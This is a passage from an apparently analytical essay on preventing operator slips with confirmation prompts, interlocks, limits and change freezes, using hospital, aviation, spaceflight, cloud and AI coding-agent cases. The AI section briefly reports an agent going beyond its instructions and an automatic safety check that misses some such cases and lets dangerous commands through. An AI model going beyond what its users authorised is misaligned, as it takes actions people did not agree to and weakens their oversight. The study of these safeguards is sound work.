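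Hospitals can also make the right patient easier to recognise without asking staff to confirm anything. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, which covered about 2.6 million orders, found fewer wrong-patient errors when the record showed the patient's photograph. In a children's hospital system, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 40 per cent lower odds, about the same as for typing. But nobody assigned the photographs at random, and a patient who arrives in a hurry may have no photograph and also be treated by busier staff. Rzewnicki and colleagues adjusted for patient, staff member and context, but such adjustments are rarely complete. Still, a photograph takes no time to confirm, so it would be worth having even if the true benefit were half as large.

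### Why people stop reading prompts

Most confirmation prompts follow a correct command, so people learn that they can safely ignore them. This habituation can begin almost at once. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found a large drop in activity in the brain's visual areas the second time people saw a security warning, and further drops after that (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*). But the brain responds less to many things people have just seen, so this result alone does not show that people would miss an important warning.

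Behaviour in daily life is better evidence. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed phone users for three weeks. Participants had to install and evaluate three Android apps a day for 15 days, according to Campus Technology's *Research* (2018), and each app listed the permissions it wanted, some of them alarming, such as permission to delete the user's photos. People heeded the warnings much less by the end of the study, but the decline was much slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

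Changing the appearance may therefore be useful, but three weeks is short compared with a career in a control room. A supervisor also needs to find the robot's number quickly, which is easier when it is always in the same place. A sensible compromise would be to keep the layout fixed and vary something else, such as the border colour.

Workload makes the problem worse. In experiments Vance presented at a security conference, people disregarded about 80 per cent of security messages that interrupted them, for example while they were typing or watching a video. They disregarded 36 per cent of messages that arrived at better moments. People who were transferring information disregarded the most, 87 per cent, and their task is close to what a pilot does when entering an instruction from air traffic control.

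A confirmation step usually can't be held for a better moment, as a security message often can, because that would delay the command too. It may disturb people less than an unrelated message, since it concerns what they have just done, but a supervisor who commands six robots in turn is already thinking about the next one when it appears. Confirming by typing a patient's details also takes about as long as the 4.4-second interruptions that made students in Altmann's study lose their place.

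Designers can force people to slow down. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested security dialogs that briefly blocked the risky choice to direct attention to the important information. In a hospital study by Green and colleagues, cited in the emergency department article, users could not close the box for 2.5 seconds, and wrong-patient orders fell by 30 per cent in the short term. That is roughly twice the effect of the single click in the trial by Adelman and colleagues, but the two studies differed in too many ways to attribute the whole difference to the pause.

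### Approving an AI agent's commands

Users of AI coding agents may see dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 93 per cent of permission requests. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 per cent.

If 97 of 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Measuring attention requires an unannounced command that users should refuse.

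Anthropic ran sessions with 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each one, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would explain that fall, but so might a difference between testers, because those who click without reading get through 50 prompts sooner.

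The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual, although they knew that somebody was evaluating them. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automatic check. But even if real users caught three times as many of the dangerous commands, they would still approve more than half of them.

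The experiment does not directly test how well prompts catch slips, because the testers had not chosen the command and could not compare it with what they had meant to type. They had to understand what the command would do, which is harder than noticing "robot 4" on the screen after meaning to choose robot 3.

Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

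Those choices can cause mode errors later. Many users write standing rules that let the agent run whole classes of commands without asking. Claude Code suspends the broadest of these rules in automatic mode and restores them as soon as the user switches to another mode. A user who leaves automatic mode to approve each command herself may therefore reactivate a rule she wrote months ago and has forgotten, and the agent will run some commands without asking.

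### Fewer prompts can catch more errors

Suppose the supervisor of the delivery robots gives 1,000 commands in a week, and five of them are slips. Her employer could require confirmation for every command or only for the 20 that disable a critical function, such as the automatic stop for obstacles. Two of the five slips are among those 20. She reads 10 per cent of the prompts if every command requires confirmation, and 60 per cent if only the 20 do. Assume that she recognises a slip whenever she reads the prompt.

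| | Prompt on all commands | Prompt on critical commands only |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts a week | 1,000 | 20 |
| Slips followed by a prompt | 5 | 2 |
| Share of prompts read | 10% | 60% |
| Slips caught | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Critical slips caught | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The selective prompt catches more than twice as many slips and requires one-fiftieth as many clicks. It would still catch more slips as long as the supervisor read more than a quarter of the rare prompts.

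The example favors selective prompts because it puts two of the five slips among only 20 commands. If slips were spread evenly, those 20 commands would contain 0.1 slips a week. The selective prompt would then catch 0.06 slips a week and the universal one 0.5, but the selective prompt would still catch six times as many critical slips (0.06 against 0.01). Which prompt is better therefore depends on how much worse a critical slip is than an ordinary one. If an ordinary slip delays a parcel and a critical one can injure a child, selective prompts are clearly better.

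People seem to pay more attention when they are asked to approve a larger decision. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent submitted for approval, compared with 3 per cent of its individual permission requests. Some of the difference reflects taste, since a user may reject a sound plan because she prefers another, but a user who rejects a plan has probably read at least some of it.

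### Undo, delay and a second person

The selective prompt lets the other 980 commands through, including the mistaken ones, so those commands should be easy to reverse. For example, Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent edit files inside the user's project without a check because the user can review the changes and restore earlier copies through version control.

Hospital staff do use an undo function. Adelman and colleagues estimated that staff in four hospitals placed 5,246 orders on the wrong patients in 2009, and the researchers could find these orders only because someone had withdrawn them. Undo takes no time until someone needs it, and repetition doesn't make it less effective. But people have to notice an error before they can undo it, and the pilots of Yeti 691 apparently never noticed theirs.

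Some actions cannot be undone. Hawaii's agency cancelled the missile alert five minutes after sending it, which stopped equipment from sending it again but did not remove the message from people's phones or tell them it was false. The official correction came 38 minutes after the alert, largely because the agency had never planned for a false alarm. It has since written a correction in advance, which is the closest it can get to undoing an alert that people have already read.

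A delay before execution gives people a short time to cancel an action that they can't undo later. For example, an email program that holds each message for ten seconds lets the sender stop one addressed to the wrong person. The delay works well for slips that people notice right after the action. By itself, it would not have stopped the false alert in Hawaii, because the officer wanted the alert to go out. If the software had also announced the live alert to the whole room, colleagues who knew about the drill could have stopped it. They first learned of it when the officer's phone sounded, a minute after he had sent the alert. However, the same delay would apply to a real missile alert, leaving people less time to take shelter.

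Requiring operators to type the target's name suits deletions and other commands that are not urgent. It could have helped at Monaca, where the valve tags were nearly identical. An engineer who typed the tag from a written work order would probably have found that it did not match the valve on the screen, but copying the tag from the screen would have confirmed the wrong valve.

Unlike the other measures, a second person can disagree about the facts. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told a US Senate committee that a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert, because only one employee believed the missile was real. The agency now requires two people for tests as well as live alerts, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018). This rule is easy to remember, but officers will approve many tests for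 every real alert, and the second approval may become as automatic as the confirmation click was.

The second person also needs independent evidence that the command is correct. If the Monaca engineer had asked one of the operators to approve the command, that operator might have agreed because of the same expectation that led the operators to dismiss the alarm. A useful second check would have required the operator to read the tag from the work order without the engineer's help.

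Software can serve as the second checker, and repetition does not make it less reliable. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. Of the 116 it let through, the testers refused only six. But in an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, the check missed 17 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software had identified the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. It had the command but had to infer the user's intention, so it was least reliable on the question a human supervisor should be best able to answer. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

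Steps that come before an action don't suit controls that people need within seconds, such as the robots' "hold" button. A faulty step can also delay people for much longer than its designers intended. While testing its new prompt, the emergency department found that staff who entered the wrong details could not order anything for that patient for the rest of the visit. The hospital fixed the fault quickly, but a supervisor whose console blocked an emergency stop would have no time to report it.

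## Do guards, interlocks and temporary restrictions work?

Guards, interlocks and change restrictions can stop an accidental change even when the supervisor is thinking about something else, whereas a confirmation step helps only if she reads it. A guard makes a control hard to operate by accident, and an interlock blocks an action unless certain conditions hold. A change restriction forbids some changes during a busy phase, or changes above a given size. All three can also hinder correct actions, and stronger safeguards generally hinder them more.

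### Spacing and shape

Designers can place controls farther apart, or shape them differently enough that operators can feel when they have the wrong one. The FAA's design standards for airliners require manufacturers to place cockpit controls so as to prevent confusion and accidental operation, and to give certain knobs standard shapes. The landing gear knob resembles a wheel, and the flap knob resembles a wing.

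Spacing controls apart and giving them different shapes does not slow anyone down in an emergency. Two accidents described earlier support doing this. On Atlas Air 3591, a hand on the speed brake lever could touch the go-around switch, and on Yeti 691, the propeller levers were next to the flap lever. But these accidents do not show how many errors better spacing would prevent. Shape also helps only where operators can feel the controls, so it would not help on touchscreens like those on the John S. McCain.

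### Guards and two-movement switches

A guard can be a cover over a button, or a latch that the operator must lift before a switch will move. A sleeve or a dropped clipboard will rarely lift the guard and then operate the control. Guards can fail, as the FAA warned in 2018 about the lock on some aircraft fuel switches. Their main limitation is that they do little to stop someone who deliberately operates the right control at the wrong time.

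SpaceShipTwo was lost this way on 31 October 2014. Scaled Composites was developing the rocket plane for Virgin Galactic, which planned to fly passengers briefly into space. SpaceShipTwo broke up over California about 13 seconds after its carrier aircraft released it, killing the copilot and seriously injuring the pilot.

For re-entry, the craft's twin tail booms could swing up by 60 degrees to slow and steady it. Locks held this system, called the feather, down until the copilot moved a handle. The NTSB's *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight* (2015) explains that he was supposed to unlock it at 1.4 times the speed of sound (Mach 1.4). He unlocked it at about Mach 0.82, some 13 to 16 seconds early, just before the air loads became too great for the actuators to hold the tail down. The tail began to rise about two seconds after he said "unlocking", and the craft started to break up less than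 two seconds later.

The handle already required two movements, to the right past a stop and then down, and the copilot made both. He evidently meant to unlock the feather, so a stiffer latch or a cover would probably have made no difference. The error resembles a mode error because unlocking it would have been correct later in the climb, but nobody knows what speed he believed they had reached.

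The copilot more likely got the order of his tasks wrong than misread the display. Two acceleration values appeared near the Mach number in the same size and colour, but the NTSB thought a misreading unlikely because he was familiar with the display and had just called out Mach 0.8 correctly. He had to do three things from memory within about 15 seconds, under vibration and acceleration he had not felt since his last powered flight 18 months earlier. If he had not unlocked the feather by Mach 1.8, the crew would have had to abandon the climb. He had unlocked it late in the simulator four days before the accident, which may have added to his worry about being late again.

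Training did not prevent the error. The copilot had flown 112 simulator runs in the preceding weeks, and nobody reported that he had unlocked the feather too soon during training. Even 112 runs without an error would not have ruled out an error rate of one in 38, because at that rate he would still have had about a 5 per cent chance of making no errors. The simulator also did not shake, and its unlocking handle took less force than the real one.

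Scaled Composites had designed a caution message that would appear if the feather was still locked at Mach 1.5. Later in the flight, another message would show when the crew could lock it again. But there was no warning against unlocking it too early. The programme manager told investigators that the company had counted on the pilot "to do the right thing". The pilot flying did not cross-check the speed either, because the workload was too high. According to SpaceNews, board member Robert Sumwalt asked at the NTSB's hearing why a single human failure should be acceptable when a single mechanical one would not be.

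### Interlocks

An interlock could have kept the feather locked until the craft reached Mach 1.4, even if the copilot moved the handle. Virgin Galactic later installed an electromechanical device on the second SpaceShipTwo to block the handle during critical phases.

However, a faulty device could stop the crew from unlocking the feather when they need it for re-entry. Virgin Galactic therefore designed the device to leave the handle free if it fails. The company also let the crew override it electrically or mechanically, with actions quite different from the normal unlocking movement.

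A simple calculation shows why the direction of failure matters. Suppose the device fails on one flight in 1,000, and a pilot tries to unlock early on one flight in 100. If the failed device leaves the handle free, an early unlocking gets through only when both things go wrong:

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

If the device fails with the handle blocked, the crew need the override on one flight in 1,000. The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two failures are independent. For a control that people rarely need in a hurry, a device that fails in the blocked position may be safer.

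The argument for this interlock is strong, but it rests on the design, not on a measured reduction in errors. Hospitals have better data. Many print a barcode on each patient's wristband, and staff scan it before giving treatment or taking blood. The scan works as an interlock if the software refuses to continue when the patient and the order do not match. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of blood samples that carried the wrong patient's name. Hospitals that identified patients electronically had less than a third as many of these errors as hospitals that relied on manual checks. The difference is large, although the hospitals may also have differed in other ways.

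Some staff still defeat the scanner by scanning a spare copy of the wristband away from the bed, so the software records a match although nobody has checked who is in the bed. An interlock is only as reliable as its evidence that the condition holds. SpaceShipTwo's interlock uses a speed reading, which a hurried pilot cannot easily fake.

A simpler interlock can catch typing errors. The guidance that Weatherford and colleagues describe recommends a check digit in patients' record numbers, which is an extra digit calculated from the others. One method multiplies the first four digits by 5, 4, 3 and 2, then picks a final digit that makes the total divisible by 11. For 4723:

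4×5 + 7×4 + 2×3 + 3×2 = 60

A check digit of 6 brings the total to 66, which is divisible by 11, so the full number is 47236. If a nurse swaps two digits and types 47326, the total is 67 and the software rejects the number. The guidance rates the evidence for check digits as medium, a rating that can rest on common sense or expert opinion alone. This method is mathematically certain to catch any single wrong digit, but it can't detect a correctly typed number that belongs to the wrong patient.

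Interlocks are also of little use if people have to switch them off to do ordinary work, as the engineer at Monaca did. An interlock on the robots' "release" button could be much less troublesome. The software could block "release" while a robot's sensors detect a trench ahead, but still let the supervisor press "hold" at any time.

### Limits on the size of a change

Some commands are dangerous only when they are large. On 28 February 2017, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS) was investigating a slow billing system for S3, a service that stores data for websites and companies. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017) reports that the engineer was authorised to do the work and followed an established procedure. The command was meant to remove a few servers, but one of its inputs was wrong and it removed many more.

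The lost servers supported two other parts of S3, including the index that records where every stored object is. Both needed a full restart, which AWS had not done in its larger regions for many years. S3 took from 9:37 a.m. until 1:54 p.m. to recover. For the first two hours, AWS could not update the status of individual services on its public status page, because the page's control panel depended on S3.

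AWS then changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would leave a subsystem below its minimum capacity. The minimum prevents the worst outcome but doesn't catch every error. Suppose a subsystem has 1,000 servers and needs at least 800, and an engineer means to remove 20. The tool would block the command if she typed 500 but would accept 200, ten times what she intended, because 800 servers would remain.

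The speed limit helps with the errors that remain:

Servers lost = removal rate × time until someone notices

If a supervisor mistakenly tells a tool to remove 200 servers and it removes five a minute, she can notice after four minutes and stop it with only 20 lost. A faster tool would have removed all 200 by then. The slower rate only helps if she can notice the mistake, so the tool should show how many servers it has removed and how many are left.

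A limit on the final state is also safer than a limit on each command. If the tool only blocked removals of more than 50 servers at a time, five removals of 50 would still take the subsystem below 800. People may well repeat a command when the first attempt seems to have had no effect.

The same limits could delay necessary work, for instance if an engineer had to isolate hundreds of infected servers quickly, and AWS's summary does not describe an emergency override. AWS writes that the change will prevent an incorrect input from causing a similar event. It is reasonable to expect this of the minimum if someone sets it correctly and updates it as the system grows, but the prediction comes from the company that built the tool. AWS also planned to divide the index into smaller sections, called cells, so that even if a wrong command got through, the failure would affect less of the system and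 recovery would be quicker.

### A limit that did not reduce errors

Hospitals also tried limiting how many patients' records a clinician can have open at once. Clinicians had described switching to another record to deal with an interruption and then placing an order without switching back, so US guidance in 2016 recommended one open record at a time.

A randomised trial published in 2019 tested this with 3,356 clinicians at a large health system in New York. Half could open only one record at a time, and the others could open up to four. The trial covered more than 12 million orders in about 4.5 million ordering sessions. The researchers counted errors in much the same way as in the trial of confirmation steps.

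| Setting | Errors per 100,000 sessions, one record allowed | Errors per 100,000 sessions, up to four allowed | Sessions with only one record open, although four were allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 157.8 | 161.3 | 34.5% |
| Hospital wards | 185.6 | 185.1 | 53.7% |
| Outpatient clinics | 7.9 | 8.2 | 83.4% |
| All settings | 90.7 | 88.0 | 66.2% |

The limit made no detectable difference in any setting. Overall, the odds of an error with the limit were 1.03 times the odds without it (95 per cent confidence interval 0.90 to 1.20).

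The final column is a reason for some caution. Clinicians who could open four records usually had only one open when they placed an order, so in about two-thirds of sessions there was nothing for the limit to change. At the hopeful end of the interval, the limit cut errors by 10 per cent. If all of that came from the 34 per cent of sessions with several records open, and those sessions had at least an average share of the errors, the reduction within them could be as high as 30 per cent:

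0.10 / 0.338 = 0.30

The emergency department is a better test because clinicians there had several records open in almost two-thirds of sessions. The interval there ran from 0.83 to 1.20, which by the same reasoning is consistent with a reduction of at most 26 per cent. The trial therefore rules out a very large benefit but not a modest one.

The limit might have failed because it makes clinicians search for records more often, and they can pick the wrong name from the list each time. It removes the chance of ordering in the wrong open record, but a clinician who deals with an interruption has to close one patient's record, open another and then find the first one again.

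The limit also had side effects. Weatherford and colleagues report that clinicians under such restrictions used a colleague's log-in or gave orders aloud for someone else to enter. A count of orders that the same person withdrew and re-entered might miss errors made this way. The revised US guidance no longer recommends the limit. Dropping it was the right decision given the trial, the workarounds and the clinicians' complaints, although the limit might have a small benefit.

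### What the rules require for urgent controls

Some controls can do great harm if operated by accident, but an operator may need them within a second. Regulators have dealt with this conflict in different ways.

*UN Regulation No 157* (UN Economic Commission for Europe, 2021) covers systems that steer a car and control its speed for long periods without further commands from the driver. The off switch must have protection against accidental use, such as requiring a long press, a double press or two inputs at once. The driver can also take over by turning the wheel, but only with a minimum force for a minimum time. The table compares these requirements with the FAA's standards for airliners.

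| Control | Protection against accidental use | What people can do in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Off switch for automated lane keeping | A long press, double press or two inputs, for example | Steer instead |
| Steering wheel during automated lane keeping | A minimum force and duration | Turn the wheel firmly |
| Autopilot disconnect | A light and sound after it disconnects | Use a quick-release control on either pilot's control wheel |
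| Thrust lever that can also cut off fuel | A lock or stop at idle, then a separate movement | Make the extra movement |
| Fuel shutoff valve | A guard | Close it, and reopen it in flight if necessary |

The car rules make the switch harder to operate and leave steering as the faster way to take over. This makes sense because a driver who has to avoid a child will turn the wheel, not look for a button. The autopilot rule requires almost no protection against accidental use of the control and relies on a warning afterwards. That is also sensible if the pilot notices quickly and can fly the aircraft by hand. Pizziol's pilots all noticed the disconnection, but half were slow to correct it.

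Fuel controls need protection both before and after an error, because a pilot must be able to cut fuel to a burning engine without mistakenly cutting it to a healthy one. A guard helps prevent the mistake, and the requirement that the crew can reopen a shutoff valve in flight gives them a chance to correct one that the guard doesn't stop. At low altitude, however, an engine may not recover in time.

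Under the UN regulation, when the driver takes over and automated lane keeping switches off, the car may not automatically continue with another function that keeps controlling its speed or steering. This rule would prevent the combination behind Tesla's override crashes, but the regulation does not apply to driver assistance systems such as Autosteer.

The vocabulary can also cause confusion. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed changing "override" to "deactivate" in the regulation's introduction, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). A driver who overrides a system may expect it to resume, but should not expect that after deactivating it. These requirements are accepted engineering practice, but meeting them does not show how often people still operate a car's or aircraft's controls by accident.

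### Restrictions during busy phases

Since 1981, US airlines have had to follow the sterile cockpit rule. During taxiing, take-off, landing and most other flight below 10,000 feet, pilots may do only what the safe operation of the aircraft requires. For example, they may not chat about unrelated matters, and the airline may not ask them to do paperwork that could wait.

The rule removes some of the demands that make errors more likely, but it does not stop anyone from operating a control. The best support for it comes from the experiments on interruptions and talking, such as Stone's. Measuring the rule's effect directly would require comparable flights with and without it, which US airlines can hardly arrange now.

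It also leaves in place much of what interrupts pilots, such as instructions from air traffic control.

A stricter approach is to forbid certain control changes during the busy phase. The NTSB took roughly this view of the McCain when it warned against reconfiguring critical controls close to other ships. This approach works only if people can make the change beforehand or leave it until later. SpaceShipTwo's crew could do neither under their procedure. Scaled Composites had them unlock the feather during the climb so that they could still abandon the flight if the locks stuck. The NTSB suggested that the company could have looked for a less critical phase for unlocking, while still protecting the crew against stuck locks.

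Software companies often ban changes for a while too. An online shop may stop releasing new software in the weeks before Christmas, when an outage would cost it most. A freeze like this postpones faults and does not necessarily prevent them. Suppose a team makes 20 changes in two weeks, and each has a 2 per cent chance of causing an outage. An outage costs £100,000 before Christmas and £20,000 in January. Delaying all 20 changes saves:

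20 × 0.02 × (£100,000 − £20,000) = £32,000

The saving shrinks if the team releases everything at once in January and the changes interfere with each other. On these figures, the freeze saves nothing if the risk per change rises from 2 to 10 per cent. Delaying a security fix could eliminate the saving even if the risk per change rises less than that, so most teams would want to exempt those fixes. A freeze on new software alone would not have stopped the command that caused the S3 outage, because the engineer was removing servers during routine troubleshooting.

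Change freezes are common, but having few outages during a December freeze is weak evidence that they work. A company would have to compare outages over the whole period, including the weeks when it releases the postponed changes.

### Emirates flight 521

Designers can also make a control stop working during a particular phase of operation. On the Boeing 777, pilots break off a landing by pressing a switch on the thrust levers, which makes the autothrottle increase engine power. The switch no longer has this effect after touchdown, because an accidental press could send the aircraft off the runway. Under FAA guidance, the ability to start an automatic go-around after touchdown is neither required nor appropriate.

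On 3 August 2016, an Emirates 777 floated a long way down the runway at Dubai, and the captain decided to go around. According to *Runway Impact during Attempted Go-Around* (GCAA, 2020), the United Arab Emirates aviation authority's report, the right main wheels had touched the runway about two and a half seconds before his decision, but neither pilot knew. Because the plane had touched down, the go-around switch had no effect when the captain pressed it, and the engines stayed at idle.

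The aircraft still had enough speed to lift off and climb to 85 feet. It then sank and hit the runway 18 seconds after the captain started the go-around. All 300 people on board survived, but a firefighter died when a fuel tank exploded.

The crew could have increased power at any time by pushing the thrust levers forward by hand. Boeing calculated that if they had done this when the copilot raised the landing gear lever, at about 58 feet, the aircraft would have sunk to within 17 feet of the runway and then climbed away safely. The captain eventually pushed the levers, but only after mistaking the loss of speed for a sudden change in the wind.

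Several things made the missing power hard to notice. In training, the autothrottle had always moved the levers for him. The mode label stayed at "IDLE", but neither pilot looked at it. The procedure required both pilots to check that power was increasing but not to say so aloud, so neither could tell that the other had missed the check. Meanwhile, the control tower gave them a new altitude and heading. The copilot repeated the instruction correctly and set the new altitude just as the aircraft began to sink.

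The restriction gave the switch two modes, working and disabled, depending on a sensor in the landing gear. A pilot who believed he was in the air had no reason to expect the switch to fail. By the usual definition this was a mode error, caused by a feature that Boeing had added to prevent accidental changes. AirlineRatings' *Emirates crash report suggests engine power came too late* quotes a Boeing manual that describes the disabled switch, so the information was available in advance. But knowing the rule would not have been enough for these pilots, because they were wrong about whether the aircraft had touched down.

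The GCAA points out that the aircraft is required to alert the pilots if the autothrottle disconnects, but not when they can no longer use the switch to start a go-around. Investigators agreed with Boeing that extra messages near touchdown could distract crews. That is a good reason not to show a message on every landing, but a much weaker reason not to show one only after a pilot has pressed the disabled switch, because that pilot urgently needs to know that the press did not work.

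The investigators also concluded that pilots would stay in control if they first pushed the levers forward by hand and then pressed the switch as the aircraft climbed. Pushing the levers by hand is the better remedy in one respect, because it increases power whether or not the wheels have touched the ground. The escape key in the text editor experiment had the same advantage. The investigators recommended that the FAA study both the switch logic and the procedures.

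The Emirates accident shows that silently refusing a command is dangerous when the person goes on to act as if it had worked. The crew had only a few seconds to discover the problem, whereas an engineer whose server command is refused can read the error message and try again. One accident does not prove that the restriction does more harm than good, because nobody has counted the landings on which a pilot pressed the switch by accident and the restriction kept the aircraft on the runway.

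### Automation that adapts to workload

Fixed restrictions depend on someone knowing in advance when supervisors will be busy. Adaptive automation, like the software the Army aviators used, responds to an estimate of the supervisor's current workload. In principle, this could relieve supervisors during an unexpected rush and keep them involved when little is happening.

Every transfer is also a mode change, and it comes when the supervisor has the least attention to spare. The Army aviators kept better track of voluntary transfers than of forced ones, but a voluntary transfer requires a busy supervisor to operate one more switch.

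The software also needs a lower threshold for returning a task than for taking it over. Suppose it takes over a task whenever a workload score exceeds 70 and returns it whenever the score falls below 70. If the score wavers between 68 and 72, the task goes back and forth every few seconds. Returning the task only when the score falls below 50 prevents this, but leaves it automated for longer than necessary.

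An estimate of workload is a poor basis for blocking a critical control, because a person may be busiest when she needs it. SpaceShipTwo's copilot was overloaded when he unlocked the feather early, but he would probably still have been busy at Mach 1.4, when he had to unlock it. A device that blocked the handle whenever he seemed overloaded could have kept it locked too long. Speed would have been a much better condition for blocking it, because speed distinguished the dangerous moment from the right one and the instruments already measured it.
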